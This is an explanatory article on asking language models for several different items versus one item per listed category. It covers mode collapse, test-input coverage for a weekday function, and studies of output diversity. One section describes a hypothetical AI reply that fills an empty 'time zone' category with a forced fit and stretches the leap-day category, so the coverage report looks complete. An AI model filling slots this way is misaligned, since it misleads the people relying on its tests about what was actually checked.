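# Asking an AI for a Number of Different Items or for One Item from Each Listed Category

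## The two instructions and what each leaves open

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give many acceptable answers to most open-ended requests. People who want several answers at once tend to ask in one of two ways. Some name a number, as in "give me five different slogans". Others list the kinds of answer they want and ask for one of each, such as a funny slogan, a slogan that mentions the price, and a slogan for parents. Programmers use both instructions to get test cases, and AI developers use them to get example texts for training other models.

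A *bare count* is an instruction that specifies how many items the user wants and says only that they must differ. A *coverage requirement* is an instruction that lists categories and requires at least one item from each. Its *category list* can be flat or a tree (a taxonomy), with broad categories split into narrower ones. A bare count leaves open what "different" means, while a coverage requirement specifies which differences count, though how well it does so depends on the list author's choice of categories.

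Coverage requirements are much older than language models. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, set out a procedure for software testers. A tester reads the description of what a program should do, picks out the properties of the input that could affect its behaviour, and divides each property into classes of similar values. One member of a class then stands in for the rest, on the assumption that if any member would expose an error, the others would too. ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, a chapter of the syllabus for a software-testing certificate, gives the name "Each Choice coverage" to the rule that tests must exercise every class at least once. (Ostrand and Balcer keep the word "category" for the property and call the classes "choices". Here a category is a class.)

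### Five different dates

Suppose a programmer has written a function that takes a date as text in the form YYYY-MM-DD and returns the day of the week. Given 2025-03-03, it should return Monday. The programmer asks an AI for "five different inputs" to test it with and gets 2025-03-03, 2025-03-04, 2025-03-05, 2025-03-06 and 2025-03-07.

That reply satisfies the instruction. The five inputs all differ, and so do the correct outputs, which run from Monday to Friday. The tests would catch a function that always answered "Monday". But a function that crashes on a typing error or rejects 29 February in every year would pass all five. A capable model might well include a leap day unprompted, but the programmer would be lucky that it interpreted "different" that way, because the request didn't ask for one.

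The programmer needed a *meaningful difference*, one that matters to the user for the task at hand and is more than a change of wording. Research papers call this functional diversity. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how varied models' answers are, counts two outputs as different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, a story retold with the same plot and new character names is still the same story. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an assistant's memory affects the variety of its answers, applies the same test and specifies that reordering an answer or adding caveats does not make it a new one.

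The test gives different results for different tasks. The dates 2025-03-03 and 2025-03-04 are two real options for someone choosing an evening for dinner, but nearly the same input for someone testing the weekday function. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a new solution separately for each kind of problem it studies. In some of its arithmetic puzzles a new route to the same total counts, while in its network-colouring problems only a new colouring does. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by the kind of variation a user would value: new creative elements for a riddle, a new method with the same answer for a mathematics problem, and no variation for a question with one correct answer. Jain and colleagues object that earlier prompts for variety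 used words like "different" or "diverse" without explaining what they meant for the task, and a request that gives only a count has the same gap.

The gap would matter less if models filled it with a broad spread of answers, and often they don't. *Mode collapse* is a model's tendency to return the same few typical answers however often someone asks. (The "mode" is the statistician's word for the most frequent value.) Researchers usually locate the cause in post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on prompting for variety, blame the people whose ratings guide that stage: raters tend to prefer familiar text, even between answers of equal quality. In their mathematical model, training then raises the original probability of each equally good answer to a power

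γ = 1 + α/β

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here α is the weight of the raters' taste for the typical, and β is the strength with which training holds the model to its original behaviour. Take two equally good answers that the untrained model would give 60% and 40% of the time. With γ = 2 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and with γ = 5 it becomes 88% to 12%. Quality played no part in that shift. Mode collapse isn't universal: *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also describes models that vary more than the data they should match. It is common enough, though, that leaving "different" to the model is a gamble.

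### One input from each category

The programmer can make the decision instead of leaving it to the model by writing a list of categories. The list below has six categories and is deliberately imperfect.

| Category | What belongs in it | A true member |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | A valid date that belongs in no other row | 2025-03-03 |
| Malformed text | Text that is not in the form YYYY-MM-DD | 03/03/2025 |
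| Impossible day | The right form, but no such day exists | 2025-04-31 |
| Leap day | 29 February in a leap year | 2024-02-29 |
| Edge of the supported range | The earliest or latest date the function accepts | 9999-12-31 |
| Time zone | Nothing | None |

Five consecutive dates in March no longer satisfy the request, because all five belong in the top row. The request now requires text that the function should reject, as well as February 29. The model doesn't have to judge what a tester would find useful, because the programmer has already decided that.

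To write the list, the programmer has to make some decisions that asking for "five different inputs" doesn't require. One is where the range of dates ends, which depends on how the function works inside. If it uses Python's date type, the range runs from year 1 to year 9999, according to the Python documentation. Another is what counts as "malformed". Python's own date reader used to accept only the form YYYY-MM-DD, but since version 3.11 it has also accepted 20191204. A programmer who goes by the function's description will call 20191204 malformed, while a function that relies on the newer reader will return "Wednesday". Either the description or the function has to change, and it is useful to find that out before testing starts.

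### Three faults in one reply

A coverage requirement assumes that its list is right. The ASTQB syllabus sets two conditions: categories must not overlap, and each must have at least one member. Labiche (2026), in *Automated Tool Support for Category-Partition Testing*, adds that the categories must together take in every possible value. The date list fails on membership and on completeness. Suppose the AI answers it like this:

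- Ordinary date: 2025-03-03
- Malformed text: 03/03/2025
- Impossible day: 2025-04-31
- Leap day: 2024-02-28
- Edge of the supported range: 9999-12-31
- Time zone: 2025-03-03+09:00

Every category has an entry, and the reply looks complete.

The last line, time zone, is an *empty category*, one that has no true member for the task at hand. The function takes a date and no time, and 3 March 2025 is a Monday in both Tokyo and Lima. A *forced fit* is an item that the model invents or takes from elsewhere because it had to put something in an empty category. Here the model has added a time-zone offset to the end of an ordinary date. The result works as a test of malformed text, which the function ought to reject, but the time-zone label is misleading. Someone who later reads the test report will see a tick beside time zones and may conclude that the function handles them. The usual remedy is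 a *none option*, explicit permission to report that a category has no true member.

The leap-day entry is wrong in another way, because this category has a true member and the model didn't give it. Putting an item in a category it belongs to only in name is *category stretching*. 28 February exists every year, so a function that wrongly rejects 29 February will still handle 2024-02-28 correctly, and the error the category was meant to catch will go unnoticed. A hurried reader will accept the entry because the date is in a leap year, one day before the leap day, which makes the label sound plausible. A none option doesn't help here, since "none" would be false.

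The remaining fault is an *omission*, which the reply doesn't show. An omission is a kind of item that matters for the task but that no listed category covers. This list has no category for input that isn't text. Another program might call the function with the number 20250303, or with the null value that many databases use for a blank field. Blank fields are common, and *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that null inputs are among the cases that model-written tests often miss. The omission here comes from the list, since the null would be missing even if the model had filled all six categories perfectly. A request can allow for such items by including an *open slot*, which is a place for an item that fits none of the listed categories.

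The standard coverage score doesn't reveal any of these problems if the scorer counts by labels. ASTQB defines coverage as the number of categories that the tests exercise, divided by the number identified. The reply scores six out of six by its labels but four out of six by true membership. A correctly labeled reply could score at most five, since nothing belongs under time zone. The forced fit therefore raises the score by labels without improving the tests. The omission doesn't lower the score under either way of counting, because the denominator includes only identified categories. A score of 100% means that the tests cover every category on the list, which is easiest for a careless author to achieve with a short list.

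The testing literature suggests that careless lists are common. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004) observe in *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation* that testers often pick categories ad hoc because they lack a systematic technique. Labiche calls a satisfactory specification of categories "notoriously difficult" to produce. Ostrand and Balcer expected flawed lists and made revision a step of their method. Their reasons for revising a list include finding that an obviously necessary test is missing, which corresponds closely to an omission from the list, and finding impossible tests, which correspond closely to an empty category.

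### When the output goes to another system

A person who asks for slogans and gets five versions of one joke will notice and ask again, which takes some time but makes up for the loose instruction. When the output goes straight into another system, nobody reads it first, so that system receives whatever satisfies the literal instruction.

If the five March dates go into an automatic test suite, the suite will report five passes each time it runs, and the programmer may not learn about the leap-day error until the next 29 February. Repetition across replies makes the problem worse. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) points out that a model's outputs can look unique to each user and still be repetitive in bulk, so a developer who sends the same request ten thousand times may collect many copies of a few inputs. A category list only partly limits this, because the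 model still chooses the item within each category. It could give 2025-03-03 as the ordinary date every time.

Wording matters most when a program scores the output and the score is used to train a model. d'Aliberti and colleagues describe the problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and training reinforces those that pass. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it is new or a repeat. An answer that is slightly more common early on is therefore reinforced more often, which makes it even more common. Rare correct answers fade because the model seldom produces them, so they are seldom reinforced.

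The same logic applies when the two instructions are used as scoring rules. If the rule is "five inputs, no two identical", consecutive dates earn full marks, so a model gains nothing by looking beyond them. If the rule is "an entry under every category", 2025-03-03+09:00 earns a mark under time zone, while a category left blank because nothing fits loses one. Training would therefore push the model towards entries that don't really fit their categories.

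Software testers ran into a mechanical version of this problem decades ago. Ostrand and Balcer used a program that combined the classes into tests "without any regard to their meaning". One of its tests for a text-search command called for an empty search pattern that contained several blanks. They fixed this by adding constraints to the specification to limit which classes could be combined. A "none" option serves a similar purpose in a request to an AI, but if a program scores the answers, its scoring rule must also accept a justified "none".

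## What a request for several different items delivers

A programmer can ask for five inputs in one message or for one input in each of five separate conversations, and may not notice making this choice. Scripts often use separate conversations because they are simplest to automate. The two methods deliver very different amounts of variety, so whether a bare count is enough depends partly on which one the programmer uses. Separate conversations are easier to analyse because a short formula covers them.

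### Five separate conversations

Suppose the programmer sends "give me an input to test this function with" five times, each in a new conversation. Every conversation starts from the same text, so no reply can influence another. Suppose also that the replies fall into the five date categories that have true members, in the proportions below. These proportions are only illustrative, but they are uneven in the way we would expect from mode collapse.

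| Category | Share of replies | Chance that five calls include it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | 60% | 99% |
| Malformed text | 20% | 67% |
| Impossible day | 10% | 41% |
| Leap day | 7% | 30% |
| Edge of the supported range | 3% | 14% |

The last column comes from working out the chance of a miss. If a category has share p, one call misses it with probability 1 − p. The calls are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one hits it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances over all the categories gives the average number of categories that n calls cover:

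expected coverage = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

With the shares in the table, five calls cover about 2.5 of the five categories on average. They cover all five only if every call lands in a different category. The probability of that is 120 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.07 × 0.03, or about 0.3%, where 120 is the number of orders in which the five categories can appear. More calls increase coverage slowly. Twenty calls cover 4.1 categories on average, and it takes 99 calls to have a 95% chance of getting at least one input from the edge of the range.

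Uneven shares are only part of the problem, because independent calls also repeat categories by chance. Even if each of the five categories had an equal share of 20%, five calls would cover only 3.4 categories on average, and would cover all five about 4% of the time.

Real models have favourites, and some are far stronger than the 60% in the table. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. Five answers drawn at random from that pool would all be "oak" 77% of the time. Parikh compares the models with American undergraduates, 31% of whom named oak first, so five of their answers would all be "oak" about 0.3% of the time. The 95% is for many models pooled together, so the rate for any single model may differ, and asking five different chatbots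 would do little to add variety.

Older tests of single models had similar results. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues drew ten separate replies to each prompt and counted the meaningfully different ones. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Some much smaller models averaged more. Llama 3.2 1B reached 6.7, although its answers were of lower quality.

Developers sometimes try to even out how often each item appears by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o on ideas for fitness products. Raising the temperature from the default of 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of distinct types of idea in a pool of 990 from 89 to 97. People given the same task produced 209. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled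 to sort.

### Five items in one reply

A model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. When it begins the third item of a list, that text includes the first two items and the instruction that the items must differ, so the model can avoid repeating the first two. This doesn't work across separate conversations, because the text of one doesn't include the items written in the others.

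A model can avoid repeating an item and still stay in the same category, though. Python's date type covers more than 3.6 million dates, nearly all of them ordinary, so ruling out 2025-03-03 because it is already listed barely changes the share of ordinary dates. A list of five will cover about as many categories as five separate calls if the model takes "different" to mean "not the same date", but it could cover every category if the model takes the word to mean "a different kind of input". Earlier items can even reduce the number of categories covered, because the most natural date to write after 2025-03-03 may well be 2025-03-04.

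Jain and colleagues, in work first posted in September 2025 and revised in April 2026, tested such requests on different kinds of task. They collected five responses to each of 344 prompts and had AI judges count how many of the five differed meaningfully, using a definition of difference suited to the task. They got the five responses through separate calls, in a single reply, or one at a time within a conversation. The single-reply prompt either said only "Generate 5 different responses" or also named what should differ, such as the problem-solving strategy for a mathematics problem, or the tone, genre and point of view for a story. In the conversations, they followed each answer with "Can you generate a different response?" or a version that named the difference.

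The table gives the averages for Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The best possible score is five, except in the top row, where it is one.

| Task | Separate calls | One reply, "different" | One reply, difference named | One at a time, "different" | One at a time, difference named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Question with many correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
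| Random pick, such as a die roll | 2.14 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Mathematics problem (strategies) | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Practical problem (solutions) | 1.40 | 4.40 | 4.86 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
| Encyclopedia-style question (perspectives) | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing (creative elements) | 1.47 | 3.05 | 4.20 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion (views) | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

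Asking only for a number of different items worked perfectly when the task was to name a Spanish-speaking country or something similar, so specifying how the items should differ could not improve the results. On mathematics problems, asking only for a number failed almost completely. Five solutions requested this way contained 1.3 strategies on average, barely more than five separate calls produced. GPT-4o did no better, with 1.1 strategies from this kind of request and 1.3 from separate calls. In creative writing, asking only for a number produced about three different pieces out of five, and naming the elements to vary raised that to more than four.

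These results fit the distinction between items and categories. Two countries with different names are different answers, but two solutions with different wording can use the same method. The five March dates look more like the mathematics solutions than the countries, although none of the experiment's tasks involved test inputs.

The columns where the prompt named the difference need careful reading, because the judges counted differences by the same criterion that the prompt spelled out. When a prompt asked for varied creative elements, for example, they counted differences in creative elements. The scores therefore show that the model could often produce a difference that the prompt named, but not that its responses varied more in other ways. This is still useful to someone who knows which difference matters. Jain and colleagues also found no significant drop in quality when they graded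 GPT-4o's responses against checklists written for each prompt.

Even with the strategy named, Claude reached only 1.9 strategies in one reply and 2.5 when it gave them one at a time. Some of the problems may not have five sensible ways to solve them. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the problems were so hard that even one correct solution was difficult.

The top row shows the opposite risk. If a question has only one correct answer, a request for a different response can only produce a rewording or a mistake. When Claude gave its answers one at a time, the plain request raised the number of different answers from 1.28 to 1.60, and any extra answer is wrong. Even without a category list, a request can therefore call for more items than exist.

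Separate calls sometimes produce more variety than a single reply. On the mathematics problems, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.75 strategies over five separate calls, but 1.92 when asked for five different solutions in one reply. Mistral 7B fell from 4.05 to 2.82. Some of the variety in the separate calls may have come from errors, since Mistral averaged 2.83 different answers across separate replies to questions with one correct answer. Still, the drop suggests that earlier items in a reply can make later ones more similar as well as more different.

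*NoveltyBench* had already tested asking for one answer at a time, with previous answers kept in the conversation, on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. All three roughly matched the variety of eight people answering the same questions. The eight were colleagues at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat their variety as a lower bound for people in general. Telling the models to be producers of unique answers, without showing them their previous answers, barely helped. Verbalized sampling, the prompting method from the 2025 paper of that name, also asks for several answers in one reply, and has the model attach a probability to each.

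### How early ideas limit later ones

The fitness-product experiments show in more detail what happens as a list grows. Deng and colleagues ran 99 sessions in which GPT-4o proposed ten products one at a time, with its earlier proposals in view, and had 99 people do the same. They then sorted every idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took. These three dimensions have 28 categories in total, and a new idea can add at most three that its session hasn't yet used.

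Both GPT-4o and the people added about one new category per idea. Deng and colleagues call this *fixation*, a term from the psychology of creativity for getting stuck on an early line of thought. They suggest that once a model's list contains, for example, a smart device that tracks progress, later ideas may tend to become further combinations of sensors and feedback.

The low rate doesn't by itself prove that early ideas narrow later ones. Independent draws from a lopsided distribution also keep repeating categories, as the coverage formula shows, even though earlier draws don't affect later ones. In the same experiment, Deng and colleagues took only the first idea from each of ten separate GPT-4o sessions, and those ten ideas covered 8.7 categories on average. A single session starts with three categories and adds about one with each of its next nine ideas, for a total of roughly twelve.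 Early ideas may well narrow a list, but ten ideas from one session still covered more categories than ten first ideas from separate sessions.

Better evidence that the order of work matters comes from changing it. In a second experiment, the model first wrote ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then expanded them into full ideas. Short titles leave less text for later ideas to imitate, and the revision happens before the model has committed itself to any details. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with these results:

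| Model | New categories per idea, plain | New categories per idea, drafted and revised | Types of idea in the pool, plain | Types of idea in the pool, drafted and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 | 1.35 | 89 | 162 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.99 | 1.41 | 68 | 144 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 1.20 | 63 | 135 |

A "type" here is a combination of goal, need and form. Each pool holds up to 990 ideas from 99 sessions. Drafting and revising raised both measures on every model but did not help people who followed the same steps. Their rate stayed at about one new category per idea.

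Besides following a different order of work, the drafting sessions produced all ten ideas together, while the plain sessions produced one at a time. Deng and colleagues checked this by running the drafting procedure one idea at a time, and it still improved variety. The drafting prompt also required bold and distinct ideas, while the plain prompt was a request for one idea and then another. Some of the gain may come from that requirement, which is already partly implied by requesting a number of ideas.

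The procedure dates back to the GPT-4 era. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compared 35 ways of asking for products that students might buy for less than $50. They scored each pool by how similar its ideas were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The pool from the plain prompt scored 0.377, the pool from drafting and revising scored 0.255, and a pool from business students scored 0.243. The comparison overstates the procedure's benefit because the two AI scores come from different versions of GPT-4.

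A fairer test in the same paper used one version throughout and generated about 1,200 ideas with each prompt. From the rate at which ideas repeated, Meincke and colleagues estimated that the plain prompt could produce about 3,700 different ideas and the drafting prompt about 4,700. The drafting prompt's advantage had faded by around the 750th idea. In about 15% of runs, the model skipped the revision on the grounds that its titles were already bold enough, and the researchers excluded those runs. A user who wants the benefit can ask to see both the original and the revised titles, to check that the revision took place.

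Drafting helps within a session but does little to vary where sessions begin, which matters to a developer who sends the same request thousands of times. To vary the starting points, Deng and colleagues gave each session a different persona, drawn at random from a large set of ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The number of types in GPT-4o's pool rose from 89 to 208, the same as in the human pool. Within each session, though, the rate of new categories fell from 1.02 to 0.88, presumably because ideas based on one persona kept returning to the same concerns. Personas and drafting together produced 264 types.

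These measures are still needed with newer models. Ten opening ideas from separate sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, while the rate within a session hardly changed. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability has made models start with similar ideas more often, though they didn't test this. Parikh compared 25 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

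### Asking for something unusual

If typical answers are the problem, one possible fix is to ask for unusual ones. When Parikh changed "Name a fruit" to "Name an unusual fruit" on an earlier panel of 44 models, the new wording mostly replaced one set of favourites with another. The number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits together made up 84%. Five draws from that pool would contain only durian and rambutan 29% of the time.

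Something similar happened without any such prompting. Ketchup was the most common condiment named in the larger panel, and when a model named a different one, it chose mustard, the runner-up, 91% of the time.

Each of these replies was a single word in its own conversation, so the census doesn't show what a model would do if asked for five unusual fruits at once. For the date function, the equivalent of durian is probably 29 February. A request for an unusual date may well produce it, which is useful the first time. But the same request in new conversations may keep producing 29 February and never produce text in the wrong format, which isn't a date at all.

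### When a count is enough

Asking only for a number of items works well when any correct item is useful as long as it isn't a repeat. For example, someone who needs five Spanish-speaking countries for a quiz can ask for five and expect to get them. But a long list of stories, solutions or test inputs may include only a few kinds.

A bare count can still be enough for such tasks if a gap would do little harm and somebody will read the result. Someone choosing a slogan, for example, can simply ask for more. The follow-up should go in the same conversation, which contains the earlier slogans, because a new conversation is likely to produce the model's usual answers again. For longer lists, it helps to draft and revise short titles before writing the full items. The number requested should also not exceed the number of good answers that exist, or the model may add bad ones to reach it.

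Asking for a number of items is a poor choice when one particular kind must appear, especially a rare one. With the illustrative shares above, even twenty separate calls would miss the edge of the date range more than half the time. Asking for all twenty in one reply would probably improve the odds, but nobody could say in advance by how much, and the programmer would have to read the list to check that the item was there.

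An intermediate option is to keep the number and say how the items should differ, as in "five inputs, each of which tests a different way the function could fail". This adds one clause to the request and needs no list of categories. It suits a programmer who knows what sort of difference matters but not yet which cases to expect. On mathematics problems, however, Claude produced only two or three distinct strategies out of five with this approach. A programmer who already knows that leap days and malformed text need testing has no reason to rely on the model to think of them.

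## How much coverage a category list adds

Naming a category changes which answers the model is likely to give. When a programmer asks for any test input, dates at the edge of the supported range may make up only 3% of what the model might suggest. When the programmer asks for the latest date the function accepts, nearly every plausible answer is at the edge of that range.

Mode collapse then becomes useful. A model seldom offers 29 February when asked for any date, but 29 February is the most typical answer to a request for a leap day. This also works within a single reply, because what the model writes after the label "Leap day" depends on that label as well as on the items above it.

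### The expected gain

With the illustrative shares used earlier, five separate plain calls covered about 2.5 of the five date categories that have true members. If the programmer instead makes one call for each category, and the model returns a true member 90% of the time, the expected coverage is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 categories. The chance of covering all five rises from 0.3% to 59%. The chance of covering the edge of the range rises most, from 14% to 90%. The chance of covering ordinary dates falls from 99% to 90%, because five plain calls almost always include one.

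More generally, let p be a category's share of plain replies and q the chance that the model gives a true member when the request names the category. Naming it once beats n plain calls if

q > 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the leap day and five calls, the right-hand side is 30%, so a model that got the leap day wrong half the time would still do better with the category named. The list adds the most coverage for categories that plain replies rarely include but the model handles reliably when asked, and it adds nothing for categories that plain replies already include.

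A list also leaves the choice within each category to the model. Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024) found in *SimpleStrat* that GPT-4 put 87% of its probability on California when asked to name a US state. If half the requests specified a state east of the Mississippi and half a state west of it, California's share would fall to at most 50%, but the model might still answer every western request with California and never name Nevada.

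### Lists for training texts

In an early demonstration, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, used ChatGPT to write news articles, product reviews and forum posts to train programs that sort texts by topic. Their plain prompt named only the topic and the kind of text. AttrPrompt also specified other attributes, in a new random combination each time. For news, these were subtopic, length, writing style and location. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their possible values, and people chose the good ones.

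Under the plain prompt, about 68% of the news articles had a North American setting and 0.7% an African one, according to a program trained to recognise locations. AttrPrompt chose at random from six continents, and the 100 articles checked by hand were spread fairly evenly among them. The real *New York Times* articles that Yu and colleagues used for comparison also leaned heavily towards North America, so the plain prompt's output resembled the newspaper in this respect. Whether an even spread is better depends on what the articles are for.

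For training, it helped. The topic-sorting programs learned more from the AttrPrompt texts in all four collections:

| Texts | Accuracy after plain prompt | Accuracy after AttrPrompt | Accuracy after real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| Amazon reviews | 57% | 66% | 82% |
| Reddit posts | 53% | 63% | 84% |
| StackExchange questions | 43% | 49% | 68% |

AttrPrompt needed only 5% of the plain prompt's query budget to match its accuracy.

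Yu and colleagues tested whether varied prompts produce better training texts because of the variety or only because the prompts are more detailed. They held one attribute fixed, such as the location, while the others still varied, and most of these restrictions lowered accuracy. They then combined the best single value of each attribute into one fixed prompt. This prompt was as detailed as the others, but its texts were significantly worse for training than texts from random combinations. Much of the benefit therefore came from the variation across prompts.

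The list made texts on the same topic less similar in all four collections, but average similarity across the whole collection rose from 0.135 to 0.182 for news and from 0.241 to 0.246 for reviews. This is likely because articles on different topics now shared the same few locations, styles and lengths. Combining list items at random can also produce requests for things that don't exist. One generated article reports a "federal budget" proposal in Tokyo, although Japan has no federal government.

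### Letting the model divide the answers

Wong and colleagues took the person out of the process. Their method, SimpleStrat, has three steps:

1. The model proposes questions that would each rule out about half of the possible answers, such as whether a state lies east or west of the Mississippi.
2. The model estimates what proportion of valid answers falls on each side of each question. The method multiplies these proportions to get a probability for every combination.
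3. A program draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and adds it to the original request.

SimpleStrat is named after stratified sampling, the pollsters' practice of dividing a population into groups (strata) and sampling from each. It relies on a model being able to produce more kinds of answer than it normally does. When Wong and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times to name one of the Great Lakes, it named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario, even at a temperature of 1.5. With SimpleStrat, all five lakes appeared.

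The gains were smaller on a wider set of questions. Wong and colleagues built 105 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with an average of 28.7 valid answers each. They asked GPT-4o each question 100 times and measured the share of valid answers that appeared at least once. SimpleStrat raised that share by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 on a separate set of hand-picked questions. The hand-picked questions may have had more obvious ways to divide their answers.

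On four Llama models, Wong and colleagues could calculate the probability of every answer directly. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far these probabilities were from an even split, which would score zero. On the Wikidata questions, SimpleStrat lowered the average divergence by 0.36, from values between 2.6 and 3.3. This was a real improvement, but some answers remained much more likely than others.

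### Five directions or one extra sentence

A category list takes work to produce, so it should be compared with a method that takes less work but does better than a plain request. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, made this comparison with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 12 creative tasks: four eight-sentence stories, five requests for an unusual use of an everyday object, and three slogans of up to six words. For each model, task and method, they collected 150 responses, each from a separate call.

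In their plain prompt, the researchers already asked for a response that was "novel and appropriate for the task". In one variation, they added a sentence telling the model to make the response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. In another, they used one planning call to have the model name five broad directions for the task, then made 30 calls for each direction with its description in the prompt. They also tried the two variations together.

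To measure variety, Ibrahim and colleagues converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and a pool's score is the average over all pairs:

D = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ [1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))], summed over all pairs i < j

Here f(xᵢ) is the embedding of response i, and n is 150. The table shows how much each method added to the plain prompt's score. The figures for directions alone are the combined gain minus the extra sentence's effect.

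| Model | Extra sentence alone | Directions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.13 |

Plain responses had an average distance of about 0.36 across the three models. The directions increased that distance two to four times as much as the extra sentence did, and using both gave roughly the sum of the two gains. An instruction to stand out rules out the model's usual answers but doesn't specify a replacement, so many calls may end up at the same second choice. For example, Parikh got durians instead of the usual fruits when the prompt said "unusual".

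Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how quickly variety accumulates. They grouped all the responses to each task into 12 or 15 clusters by meaning and measured how evenly a pool of responses spread over them. With both directions and the extra sentence, an average of only 7.4 responses matched the spread of a full pool of 150 plain responses. With the extra sentence alone, the average was 17.9, and some of those pools never matched it.

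Automatic scores showed no loss of quality. The extra sentence alone raised the scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the model, and adding it to the directions also improved quality. The directions alone showed no reliable gain once the researchers left out the slogans. The slogan score is somewhat suspect because it rewards a slogan for not sharing phrases with the others, which is close to rewarding variety twice. Ibrahim and colleagues got the same general result when they replaced it with creativity ratings from GPT-5.4, but no people rated the responses.

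The extra sentence added about 10% more tokens, the pieces of text providers charge for. On GPT-5.4, directions with the extra sentence used 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. The main competitor was a two-round method that showed each call three earlier responses and told the model to write something different. It produced almost the same variety on GPT-5.4 but used 3.7 times as many tokens, because it first needed a full pool of responses. This comparison is less relevant for someone who already has a batch of responses.

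Unlike a tester's categories, these directions came from a planning prompt that told the model to prefer groups of roughly equal size over "isolating rare edge cases". That makes sense for slogans, but the cases a tester most needs can be rare, such as a leap day or the last day of the year 9999. The experiment shows that directions spread a large pool more widely, but not that a model's own list would include those cases.

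### Many short outlines

With five directions for 150 responses, 30 calls still share each set of instructions. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) gave each response its own instructions. In one version of their method, the model first wrote 20 outlines in a single call, each with four to six keywords for features such as tone, format, point of view and focus. They instructed the model not to let any two outlines share more than one keyword. The model then wrote one text from each outline.

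They tested this on five collections of prompts and four models. GPT-5.3-Chat rated how different each pair of texts was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the quality of each text on another ten-point scale. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Prompts | Variety, plain | Variety, outlines | Quality, plain | Quality, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 2.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
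| *NoveltyBench* | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Arguments on debate topics | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Poems | 2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Short stories | 1.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

Larger models also gained variety, though quality didn't always rise. On poems, GPT-5-mini's variety rose from 2.4 to 8.8, while its quality fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.2.

Two further tests support the idea that the content of the outlines caused the gain. In one competing method, the model wrote a random string of characters before each answer and used it as a seed. The string made each call different but gave no guidance on what to write, and on everyday requests it left Qwen3-4B's variety almost unchanged, at 2.2. Zhang, Xin and Zhong built outlines by choosing one value for each of four dimensions, then forced the outlines to share values on more and more dimensions. As the outlines became more alike, so did the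 finished texts, though by their measure only about half of the outlines' variety reached the texts even when no values had to match.

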